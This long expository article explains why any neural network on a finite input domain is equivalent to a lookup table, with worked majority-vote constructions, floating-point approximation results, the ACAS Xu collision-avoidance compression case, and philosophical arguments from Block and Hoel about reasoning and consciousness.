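# Neural networks as lookup tables: what the equivalence proves and what it leaves open about generalisation

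## Functions, tables and neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple steps, such as multiplications and additions. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a set of examples. A lookup table is a list with one row for each possible input, giving the output for that input. When the number of possible inputs is finite, a lookup table can in principle reproduce everything a given network does, and for any such table there is a network that reproduces it. The proof is short and nobody disputes it. People disagree about what follows from it, especially whether it explains why trained networks often give right answers to inputs that were absent from their training, or makes that success less significant.

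### Functions on a finite domain

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. It need not have a formula. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives naming a piece of music from a short sample and translating a Chinese text into English as examples. It describes translation as many functions, because most texts have several acceptable translations. The set of inputs is the function's domain. The domain is finite if someone could in principle list every member of it.

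Three bits make a domain small enough to list on a page. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. Think of three judges who each vote no (0) or yes (1), with the majority deciding. The whole function is this table:

| First bit | Second bit | Third bit | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
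| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A computer that uses this table reads the three bits as a binary number between 0 and 7 and fetches the entry at that position, without counting votes. The input 101 is five in binary, and position five (counting from zero) holds a 1.

A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels is also a string of 784 bits. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, used images of handwritten digits in this format for the task of telling 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The output is again a single bit, so the table looks like the one above with more columns on the left. It has 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10²³⁶. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digit images, has 60,000 training examples.

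The language models behind today's chatbots read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The number of tokens a model can read at once is also limited, and this limit is called the context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, point out that these two limits mean all the possible inputs can be listed. With T tokens in the vocabulary and a context window of K tokens, there are T + T² + … + Tᴷ possible inputs, and the last term is much larger than the others combined. For each input, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A chat program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot can therefore answer the same question differently each time, even though the underlying function from text to probabilities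 stays fixed.

Zekri and colleagues also built a miniature version with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. They trained a small language model on a sequence of forty digits in which each new digit depended on whether the previous three had an even sum. Only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 inputs of one to three tokens are possible, so they could run the model on every one and record its complete table.

Nobody will do that for a full-sized model. gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a window of 131,072 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The number of full-length texts it could receive has about 695,000 digits. Kimi K3 has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so the corresponding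 number has about 5.5 million digits.

Nearly all of those texts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests a more realistic count of roughly T × bᴷ⁻¹, where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly follow at a typical point and is far smaller than T. This is still far too many texts to tabulate. Even if b were only ten, the number of sensible full-length texts for gpt-oss-120b would have about 131,000 digits. But the domain is finite, which is all the equivalence between tables and networks requires. The equivalence also covers sounds and photographs, because a computer stores each loudness or brightness value in a fixed number of bits.

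### Weighted sums, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the result, z. A common choice, and the easiest to work by hand, is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which changes a negative z to 0 and leaves a positive z unchanged.

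A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. In the simplest networks there is one such layer, the hidden layer, between the input and the output, and the output is a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce. With the ReLU as activation function, the formula for a shallow network in the University of Illinois' *Deep learning theory lecture notes* becomes

f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ · max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ)

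Here x is the list of input numbers, m is the number of hidden units, w₁·x is the weighted sum that the first hidden unit computes, b₁ is that unit's bias, and a₁ is the weight on its result in the output. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

Two hidden units are enough for the majority vote. Let both give weight 1 to each of the three bits, so that each forms the number of yes votes, s. Let the first have bias −1 and the second bias −2, and let the output add the first and subtract the second:

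f = max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2)

With zero or one yes votes, both terms are 0, so the output is 0. With two, the output is 1 − 0 = 1, and with three it is 2 − 1 = 1. The network gives the right answer for all eight rows using ten parameters: six weights on the inputs, two biases and two weights on the output.

Deeper networks repeat the step, each layer taking the previous layer's results as its inputs. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion. Both use more elaborate activation functions than the ReLU, and both also use attention, which combines information from different places in the text. None of this affects the point about tables, because Zekri and colleagues assume only that the model ends by producing probabilities.

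Changing a network's parameters generally changes the function it computes. The network's expressive power is the set of functions that some choice of parameters can produce. When the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it explained the model's size by saying that "more parameters mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities" (quoted in Xinhua, *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model*, 2026). Expressive power can fairly be called a ceiling too, because it limits what a network could do with the best possible parameters. Finding good parameters is a separate problem. As *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* notes, a proof that some network translates Chinese into English doesn't provide a good technique for constructing that network, or even for recognising it.

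Training is the usual way to look for suitable parameters. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples with known correct outputs, and measures the error. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, moves each one a little in the direction that helps, and repeats the process many times. For a language model, the examples come from ordinary text. The input is a passage up to some point, and the correct output is the next token in the text.

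### Training rows and unseen rows

The training data supply the answers for some rows of the full table, called the training rows, and leave the rest, called the unseen rows, blank. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Zekri and colleagues compare about 5 × 10¹¹ training tokens with a table that has roughly 10⁹⁶³² probabilities to get right.

A network generalises when it gives correct outputs for unseen rows of the table. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define generalisation as the ability to perform well on "previously unobserved inputs", and generalisation error as the expected error on a new input. Researchers estimate this error by holding back some examples from training. MNIST, for instance, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a network's score on the test images indicates how well it would do on other digits.

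This score weights each row by how often it turns up, rather than averaging equally over all the unseen rows. The weighting follows from the usual assumption, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* spells out, that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Most of the 10²³⁶ possible images look like static, and nobody needs them classified as low or high digits. A network with 98% accuracy on test digits may give arbitrary answers on nearly every row of the full table and still generalise well in this sense. Inputs of a kind that the training data never included are a harder problem, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training set gives no information about them.

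A good score on the training rows does not guarantee a good score on other rows. Boston University's course material *Generalization* shows this with polynomials instead of networks, fitting them to points generated from a sine wave. As the degree of the polynomial rises, the error on those points falls until it reaches zero. On new points from the same source, the error is lowest at degree three, and higher-degree polynomials do worse.

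The simplest form of learning is to fill in a lookup table from the examples and do nothing more. Chatterjee works through a case with three bits and seven examples, some of which contradict one another. The input 000 appears once with the answer 0 and twice with the answer 1. The procedure keeps the most frequent answer for each row, so 000 gets a 1. Four of the eight rows never occur in the examples, and a fifth, 110, occurs once with each answer. For these five the procedure picks an answer at random. No other table could do better on the seven examples, but this one is right on the unseen rows only by luck. With 784 bits instead of three, almost the entire table would consist of random picks. A network trained on the same examples also gives an answer for every unseen row, and the hard part of the subject is explaining why those answers should be any better than random ones.

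### What a system computes and how it computes it

A multiplication table printed up to 12 × 12 and the method of long multiplication give the same answer for each of the table's 144 entries, such as 56 for 7 × 8. They therefore compute the same function on that domain, since a function is defined by the output it gives for each input. But the table takes up more paper with every number it covers, and a reader can find an answer in one glance. The instructions for long multiplication fit on an index card and take several steps to carry out. They also work for 13 × 14, which is not in the table.

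Logicians have two corresponding concepts of a function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains, set theory treats a function as a set of input-output pairs, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. The lambda calculus, a formal notation for computation, treats a function as a rule for getting from input to output. In the entry's example, adding one gives the same result for every number as adding two and then subtracting one, but the rules are different, so someone who thinks of functions as rules has reason to count them as two. The entry adds that there is no general way to decide whether two rules always agree. On a finite domain, it is possible in principle to compare their outputs for every input. This takes eight comparisons for three-bit inputs but is infeasible for 784-bit images, so researchers who want to know whether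 two networks agree have to rely on samples or on a proof.

The majority vote has already appeared as a table of eight stored answers and as a network that adds up the votes and applies two thresholds. A third version could check each pair of judges and output 1 if both judges in any pair voted yes. All three compute the same function, so an observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell them apart. Looking inside would easily show which one is the table, since only the table has a separate entry for each input. The inside of a trained network with several billion parameters is much harder to interpret.

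Networks and tables are equivalent in what they compute, and people have interpreted this in three ways. Some argue that a network only stores answers, and that saying it understands or reasons adds nothing to a list of the table's rows. Critics reply that the full table for any interesting task is far too large to exist, so a network that does the task with a few billion or trillion parameters must be doing something other than storing the table. Others argue that the equivalence holds for good and useless networks alike, so it can neither explain why some networks generalise nor show that they do not.

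## Why every table is a network, and every network on finite inputs is a table

All three interpretations start from the same proof, which is short enough to check by hand. Turning a network into a table takes almost no argument. The other direction requires constructing a network from a table, which can be done in several ways.

### From a network to its table

If a network has fixed parameters and a finite domain, we can run it on every input and record each output. The resulting list is a lookup table for the function the network computes. For the majority network with two hidden units, this takes eight runs and reproduces the eight-row table. The argument requires only that each run ends and that the same input always gives the same output, so it holds for any number of layers, any activation function, and any other computer program that meets these two conditions.

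Engineers can use this direction to prove that a small network controlling a machine never issues a dangerous command. Proving this by reasoning through the network's layers is hard. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead describe rounding every input to one of a limited set of values before it reaches the network. The proof then consists of running the network on every possible rounded input and checking the outputs. This works for networks of any size or design because nobody has to analyse their interior, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of input variables. With ten values per variable, five variables need 100,000 runs and ten variables need ten billion.

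### From a table to a network

Suppose the table has one row for every string of d bits. Pick a row r, and let |r| be the number of 1s in it. The network gets one hidden unit for this row:

h(x) = max(0, (sum of the xᵢ where rᵢ = 1) − (sum of the xᵢ where rᵢ = 0) − |r| + 1)

This is an ordinary ReLU unit with weight 1 on each bit that is 1 in the row, weight −1 on each bit that is 0, and bias 1 − |r|.

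When the input is r itself, the first sum is |r| and the second is 0, so the unit outputs |r| − 0 − |r| + 1 = 1. Each bit that differs from r lowers the value inside the brackets by 1, because it either reduces the first sum by one (where r has a 1) or increases the second by one (where r has a 0). An input that differs in k ≥ 1 places therefore gives 1 − k, which is at most 0, and the ReLU outputs 0. Because the unit is active only when the input is r, it is called an indicator unit.

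Each row gets its own indicator unit, whose output weight is the row's entry in the table. For any input, one unit produces 1 and all the others produce 0, so the weighted sum is the table's entry for that input, which completes the proof. If the table has several output columns, such as a probability for each possible next token, each column gets its own output weights on the same hidden units. Inputs that are not bit strings first need a binary code, which exists for any finite domain.

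In the majority table, the four rows with output 0 would have an output weight of 0, so their units can go. The rows 011, 101, 110 and 111 remain:

f = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − x₁ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

For the input 101, the values inside the four brackets are −1, 1, −1 and 0, so the output is 1. For 100 they are −2, 0, 0 and −1, and the output is 0.

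This network is effectively a lookup table, but it uses d + 2 parameters for each row (d input weights, a bias and an output weight), whereas the table stores a single entry.

### Majority with a single unit

A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a set value, and 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit can compute the majority vote by outputting 1 if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5. It gives the same eight answers as the four indicator units but uses four numbers instead of twenty, and no part of it corresponds to any single row of the table.

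Changing one row of a table takes at most a small edit to the indicator network, but can be impossible with a single threshold unit. Suppose the answer for 000 has to change from 0 to 1. The indicator network needs one more unit, max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which leaves the other seven rows unchanged. No single threshold unit can produce the new table. Going from 000 to 001 must change the output from 1 to 0, which requires a negative weight on the third bit, but going from 010 to 011 must change it from 0 to 1, which requires a positive weight on the same bit. A single threshold unit can produce 104 of the 256 possible tables for three bits, while indicator units can produce all 256 because each unit affects only its own row.

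The mechanisms can also give different outputs on inputs outside the table. If all three inputs are 0.6, the threshold unit receives 1.8 and outputs 1. In the indicator network, three of the brackets equal −0.4 and the fourth equals −0.2, so the network outputs 0. Both outputs are consistent with the equivalence, which covers only the eight listed inputs.

### Any labels on n points with 2n + d parameters

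A network can be much smaller if it has to be right only on the training rows. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d parameters can produce any chosen outputs for n different inputs of d numbers each.

1. Project the inputs onto a line. Choose d weights so that the weighted sum v = a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d is different for each of the n inputs. Nearly any choice works, since the inputs themselves are different. Sort the inputs by this sum, so that v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ.
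2. Interleave the thresholds. Give the network n hidden units that all use the same sum v, and choose thresholds with b₁ < v₁ < b₂ < v₂ < … < bₙ < vₙ. Unit j produces max(0, v − bⱼ), which is 0 for every input before the j-th and positive from the j-th onwards.
3. Solve for the output weights in order. The input with sum v₁ activates only unit 1, so the desired output for that input fixes the weight w₁. The input with sum v₂ activates units 1 and 2, and since w₁ is already known, the desired output fixes w₂. The process continues until all n weights have values.

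The matrix for the equations in step 3 is triangular, with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, so the equations have exactly one solution. The network has d projection weights, n thresholds and n output weights.

To apply these steps to the majority vote, let v = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, which reads the three bits as a binary number from 0 to 7. The desired outputs for v = 0 to 7 are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Zhang and colleagues put each threshold strictly between two neighbouring values of v. Putting it on the lower value also works, because a unit outputs 0 at its threshold. This keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers, with thresholds −1, 0, 1, …, 6.

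The first three outputs are 0, so the first three weights are 0. At v = 3, the unit with threshold 2 produces 1 and the desired output is 1, so its weight is 1. At v = 4, the same unit produces 2 but the desired output is 0, so the unit with threshold 3, which produces 1 there, gets the weight −2. The remaining weights come out as 2, −1 and 0:

f = max(0, v − 2) − 2·max(0, v − 3) + 2·max(0, v − 4) − max(0, v − 5)

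For 110, v is 6 and the output is 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1. This third mechanism for the same table doesn't count votes, and none of its units belongs to a single row. For high values of v, several units are active at once and partly cancel to give the right answer. Yet the method doesn't depend on any pattern in the outputs and would work just as well if all eight were chosen by coin toss. Someone looking for storage by searching for units that each respond to one input would miss it here.

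For the 60,000 MNIST training images, with 784 pixels each, one indicator unit per image would take about 47 million parameters, while the 2n + d formula gives 120,784. The hidden layer still has one unit per image, but Zhang and colleagues also show how to exchange width for depth. They divide the line of projected sums into intervals, give each interval its own layer, and add a selector that passes on the output of the layer whose interval contains the input's sum. With k layers, each layer needs only about n/k units, and the total parameter count stays roughly proportional to n + d.

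The theorem concerns expressive power only. Its parameters are calculated directly, without any training. The same paper's experiments with random labels showed that ordinary training can also fit arbitrary labels exactly.

### Continuous functions and the numbers inside a computer

The universal approximation theorem, the best-known result on the expressive power of networks, applies to inputs that are real numbers, which nobody can list in full even between 0 and 1. George Cybenko published a version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. As *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* states it, for any continuous function f and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output g(x) satisfies |g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x. The theorem therefore guarantees only an approximate match, and only for functions without sudden jumps.

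The book's demonstration builds something close to a table. It uses the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a very large input weight, the rise is practically a step. The bias determines where the step occurs, so a weight of 1000 and a bias of −200 put it at 0.2. Two units with steps at 0.2 and 0.4 and output weights h and −h make a bump of height h between those points. A row of narrow bumps, each as high as the function at that place, approximates the whole curve, and more bumps give a closer match. The book describes this as using the network "to build a lookup table for the function". Each bump acts like an indicator unit that is active over a short interval instead of at a single input.

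Real computers represent real numbers in floating point, using a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent. They round every result to the nearest number the format can hold. A 32-bit format has 2³² bit patterns, or about 4.3 billion. Each input therefore has finitely many possible values, which makes the domain finite again and an exact match possible.

Rounding makes the proof harder. An earlier proof for real numbers relies on a small network that returns the smaller of two inputs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, in floating-point arithmetic, this network returns 0 for the inputs 1 and a certain tiny positive number. The indicator units for bit strings avoid this problem because they compute only whole numbers small enough for the format to hold exactly, and only one term of the final sum can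 differ from 0. But they take bits as inputs, so a network that reads floating-point numbers directly needs another design.

One such design closely resembles the indicator proof. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses units that output 1 when their input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For each of the d input numbers, one unit checks whether it is at least some lower limit and another checks whether it is at most some upper limit. A further unit checks that all 2d conditions hold. If each lower limit equals its upper limit, only one input passes. A sum of n such detectors, each weighted by its desired output, reproduces any n input-output pairs with 6dn + 2n parameters.

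Hwang and colleagues proved the general result. For any function of d real numbers, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose output exactly equals the function's value rounded to a floating-point number, for every input between −1 and 1 that the format can hold. The theorem covers ReLU and most other activation functions in practical use.

It even covers the identity, which leaves z unchanged. In exact arithmetic the identity would not work, because layers that use it combine into one weighted sum plus a constant. Such a sum can't compute the majority vote. The output 0 for 000, 100, 010 and 001 forces the constant and all three weights to be 0, so 111 also gives 0 instead of 1. Rounding changes this. If δ is so small that 1 + δ rounds to 1, then (1 + δ) − 1 gives 0 instead of δ. Repeated additions can therefore produce jumps and bends that no exact weighted sum has, and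 the proof uses these rounding errors.

A stronger form of the theorem is about robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. Interval analysis can prove robustness with little computation. It replaces each input number with a range and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output, though this range is usually much too wide. Hwang and colleagues prove that some network reproduces the rounded function and makes the calculated range exactly as wide as it should be. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the best networks without such proofs exceed 99% accuracy, while Hwang and colleagues put the best provably robust ones below 63%. If networks may be as large as necessary, limited expressive power can't be the reason for that gap, and the difficulty is in finding the parameters.

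The 2025 proof assumes that a network adds the terms of each sum from left to right and rounds each activation function perfectly. In floating-point arithmetic, however, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and graphics processors add in whatever order suits the hardware. Software also computes functions such as the hyperbolic tangent with small errors in the last digit. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removes both assumptions. It shows that, for any given order of addition and for errors of up to ten units in the last digit, four-layer networks with the usual activation functions can still represent every function on a very wide range of floating-point inputs.

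The 2026 paper also identifies a case in which a network cannot reproduce every table. If two inputs produce the same result in every possible first-layer unit, later layers receive identical values for both, so the network must give them the same output. This happens when the activation function is the cosine, the hyperbolic cosine, 1 + x² or the bell curve, and the domain includes both 0 and fairly large numbers. All four functions are flat around zero. A weight big enough to separate 0 from the smallest positive number would make the largest inputs overflow, while with a smaller weight the difference disappears in the flat part or in rounding. A network can therefore reproduce any table if its activation function is suitable, as the ReLU and the others in common use are.

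### Where the equivalence needs care

Both directions of the proof assume a fixed function of a finite input. Many systems built around networks don't seem to fit that description, but most of them can be made to fit by adding columns to the table.

A chatbot that picks its next token at random can still be written as a table. Each row can hold the probabilities of the possible next tokens, or the random number that decides the draw can be another input. Outputs can also vary with the order in which the machine adds numbers. The 2026 theorem assumes a fixed order. If the order changes between runs, the same parameters can produce slightly different outputs, and the system has one table for each order.

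Memory between calls is a similar case. Imagine a device that receives the judges' votes one at a time and turns on a lamp at the second yes. The input 1 turns on the lamp only sometimes, so a table whose only input column is the current vote can't describe the device. A table with a second input column for the number of earlier yes votes (0, 1, or 2 or more) can. It has six rows, each giving the state of the lamp and the new count. This works for any finite memory, but it multiplies the number of rows by the number of possible memory states.

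Learning during use changes the parameters, so the network computes a different function, with a different table, after each change. A single table for the whole process would have to include the parameters in its memory column. They occupy a finite number of bits, so the domain would stay finite, but the table would be even larger than those for language models. If a system calls a calculator, a search engine or another program, its answers also depend on more than the user's input. The network inside still has a table, with the tools' replies among its inputs. The whole system has one only if the tools do, and a search engine's replies to the same query change from day to day.

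The equivalence fails for unbounded inputs. A one-line program can report the majority among any odd number of voters, but no finite table can, because there is always a longer list of votes than the table covers. The equivalence also fails for a machine with unlimited memory. Hwang and colleagues cite proofs that recurrent networks and transformers (the design behind most language models) can carry out any computation if they calculate with fractions of unlimited precision. No physical computer has unlimited precision, so every network that has ever run belongs to the finite case. But a one-line program and a huge table still behave differently on longer inputs, and the finite equivalence doesn't address that difference.

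### Neurons as tables in hardware

Chip designers replace parts of networks with tables for speed. Computing a sigmoid takes an exponential and a division, while fetching a stored value takes one step. Some designs turn a whole unit, or a small group of units, into a table that maps input bits directly to output bits. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (Khataei and Bazargan, 2026) gives the size of a table with w input bits and u output bits as u × 2ʷ bits. A table with 12 bits in and 12 bits out therefore takes 49,152 bits, or 6 kilobytes, but one with 24 bits in and 24 bits out takes about 50 megabytes for a single function. For this reason, designers seldom use plain tables beyond 12 input bits. That is enough for a unit with three four-bit inputs, but far too few for a unit that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

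Tables for smooth functions contain a lot of repetition, which Khataei and Bazargan use to compress them. Their method cuts a table into short stretches and stores each one as its smallest value plus the differences from it, which need fewer bits. Many stretches of differences are then identical, or identical after shifting the digits to the right, so one copy can serve for several. For a set of nonlinear functions at 12 bits, this reduced the storage by 80% on average, and for multiplication by a constant by 94%, without changing any entries. A table of coin tosses would hardly shrink. The number of rows depends only on the number of input bits, but the storage a function needs also depends on how regular its outputs are.

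### An aircraft table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft, is a large example of the opposite translation, from table to network. Each row of its table for horizontal manoeuvres describes an encounter by seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. The last is a memory column like the one for the lamp. For each encounter, the table holds five scores, one each for doing nothing ("clear of conflict"), turning weakly left, strongly left, weakly right and strongly right. The system recommends the option with the best score.

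Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version of the collision avoidance table with 120 million rows. Its 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, but older aircraft computers have room for less than 120 megabytes. An exact copy made of indicator units would have been larger than the table, so Julian and colleagues instead trained a network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters on the table's rows. The network takes up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

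The network copies the table only approximately. Its typical error in a score was 0.92, compared with 17.9 for a fitted weighted sum. Its recommendation differed from the table's in 2.02% of rows, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 megabytes. The results depended heavily on how training measured error. With the usual squared error, which treats all deviations alike, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn recommendations, because the best and second-best scores are often close together. Julian and colleagues added a penalty for errors that could change which option scores best, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

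The network was also fifty times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues split the rows into 45 groups and trained a small network on each. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks led to a near collision with probability 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the result shows that a copy with errors can perform about as well as the original. Their explanation is that real encounters fall between the rows of the table, where the system uses the nearest row, while a network's scores change smoothly from one row to the next.

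Average performance is not enough for an aircraft, and the prototype networks became a standard test for verification methods. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about ReLU networks, for example that a set of networks always recommends a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran object that such statements concern one recommendation at a time, whereas a collision results from a series of recommendations and from how the aircraft moves between them. They worked backwards from collisions in one-second steps, running the networks on rounded positions, speeds and headings to find which earlier situations would have led there. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the recommendations, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters in which following the original, unrounded networks ends in a collision.

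Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared the networks with the tables row by row. They used five tables, one for each possible previous recommendation, and tested one of the widely used small networks against each. They also built an exact alternative, a binary decision diagram, which tests one input bit at a time and merges all branches that continue in the same way. For the majority vote, it tests the first two bits and returns their value if they agree. If they differ, it returns the third bit. The diagram needs one test for the first bit, two for the second (one for each value of the first) and one for the third, which both cases of disagreement share, so four tests replace eight rows.

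| Form | Storage per table | Agreement with the table's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | exact |
| Nine small networks | 0.5 MB | 92–99% of "clear of conflict" rows, 57–70% of turn rows |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | exact |

The diagrams store only the recommendation and not the five scores, which accounts for part of the saving. Even so, they show that an exact copy of the recommendations in a table with nearly 90 million rows can be a few hundred times smaller than the table. Boniol and colleagues confirmed that the copy was exact by running the finished program on every row.

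The networks did worst on the turn rows, where mistakes are most dangerous. Most rows in the table involve no conflict, so the average can be good despite these errors. The figures for turns are also far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported. Some of the gap may be due to different versions of the table, since the five 2026 tables have almost 450 million rows in total and the 2018 table had 120 million.

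Boniol and colleagues then checked ten safety statements from *Reluplex* on the tables themselves. Four were false for at least one of the five tables, although *Reluplex* had verified several such statements on some of the networks. When a statement is false for a table, a network trained to copy that table can satisfy the statement only by differing from the table. Whether that difference is an error depends on whether engineers take the table or the safety requirement as the standard.

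## The case that a network is mere storage, and the reply from size

The aircraft networks replaced a table that engineers had already computed. Philosophers had long discussed the reverse exchange, in which a system that appears to think is replaced by an imaginary table that gives the same answers. If the table plainly doesn't think, then the answers alone can't prove that the system does.

### A table of every sensible conversation

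The argument began as an objection to the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a program, and the program passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that a definition of thinking must also consider "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted in McDermott, 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*). McDermott credits McCarthy with the first mention, in passing, of a table that could pass the test.

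The philosopher Ned Block gave the first thorough version in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Programmers store every conversation in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary, sensible person. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next message, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

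In a smaller version of the table, the programmers store only one reply to each message the judge could send at each point in the conversation. McDermott calculates that with a limit of 500 characters per message and the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, there are about 10⁹⁸⁹ possible opening messages of full length. He adds that the table must also store when each letter appears, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and that the judges must not compare notes, because two who typed the same messages could get the same replies, letter for letter.

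Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Psychologism, as Block calls the general position, holds that whether behaviour is intelligent "depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it". On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them is intelligent.

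The argument is strong when applied to neural networks, as long as its conclusion is modest. For any network with fixed parameters, there is a lookup table that gives exactly the same outputs, and fetching an entry from a table is not reasoning. So correct answers alone, however many, don't prove that a network reasons. That claim needs a further premise or evidence, for example about the network's size or what happens inside it.

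The equivalence doesn't show that the network merely stores answers. The majority network with two hidden units has the same table as the plain list of eight rows, but only the network adds up the votes. If having the same table were enough to make the network a list, it would also make the list a vote counter.

### Traces of human language

One form of the storage view is that a language model returns what people have already written. This is more plausible than the claim that the model contains a table of conversations, which few people would make. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, describes language models as "systems capable of recombining those traces in contextually compelling ways", where the traces are diaries, fiction, testimony and other records of people's inner lives. Khadangi compares the models to a mirror and holds that "extraordinary behavioral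 competence settles surprisingly little about phenomenal consciousness", meaning whether there is any experience behind the words.

Khadangi's argument is about consciousness and is compatible with models that reason. But someone who also doubts that models reason could use the mirror comparison to argue that the intelligence in the answers belongs to the people who wrote the training text, just as Block attributed his machine's intelligence to its programmers.

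However, anyone who describes a network as "recombining" old sentences has largely conceded that it does more than store them. Recombination can produce a text that nobody has written before, whereas a lookup table only returns entries that somebody put there. Something in the system has to determine which pieces go together.

The same gap appears in technical work that uses the vocabulary of storage. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* treats a model's memory as a table of probabilities for going from one token to the next. But its method teaches the model a new word by representing it as a mixture of a few familiar tokens, rather than by filling in a new row entry by entry. The number of examples needed grows with the number of tokens in the mixture, and hardly at all with the size of the vocabulary. In a plain lookup table, the existing rows would not help to fill in a new one.

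### The table as an argument against machine consciousness

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the table. A scientific theory of consciousness predicts what a system experiences, if anything, from its inner workings. Researchers then test the prediction against what the system reports and does. A lookup table has almost no inner workings, since nothing in it changes and no information flows between its parts. A theory that predicted a table was conscious could therefore base that prediction only on the table's answers. Hoel calls such a theory trivial because the same answers are also used to test it, so its prediction could never fail.

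The next step uses the universal approximation theorem to connect a language model to a table through a network with one hidden layer. All three give the same answers, at least to any desired accuracy. Suppose that, under some theory, the language model is conscious because of an inner feature, such as its many layers, and the table is not conscious. Replacing the model with the table then changes the theory's prediction but not the behavioural evidence, and Hoel takes this mismatch to refute the theory. If both are conscious under the theory, it is trivial. That leaves no informative, testable theory on which current language models are conscious. Assuming that some informative, testable theory of consciousness is true, Hoel concludes that these models are not conscious.

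Hoel thinks the argument does not apply to people because they go on learning, whereas a deployed model's parameters stay fixed. The same exemption could apply to machines that learn during use. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (November 2026), Hoel accepts that adding even minimal learning of this kind would invalidate the earlier proof. The paper instead proposes making networks more like lookup tables, so that fewer theories of consciousness could apply to them.

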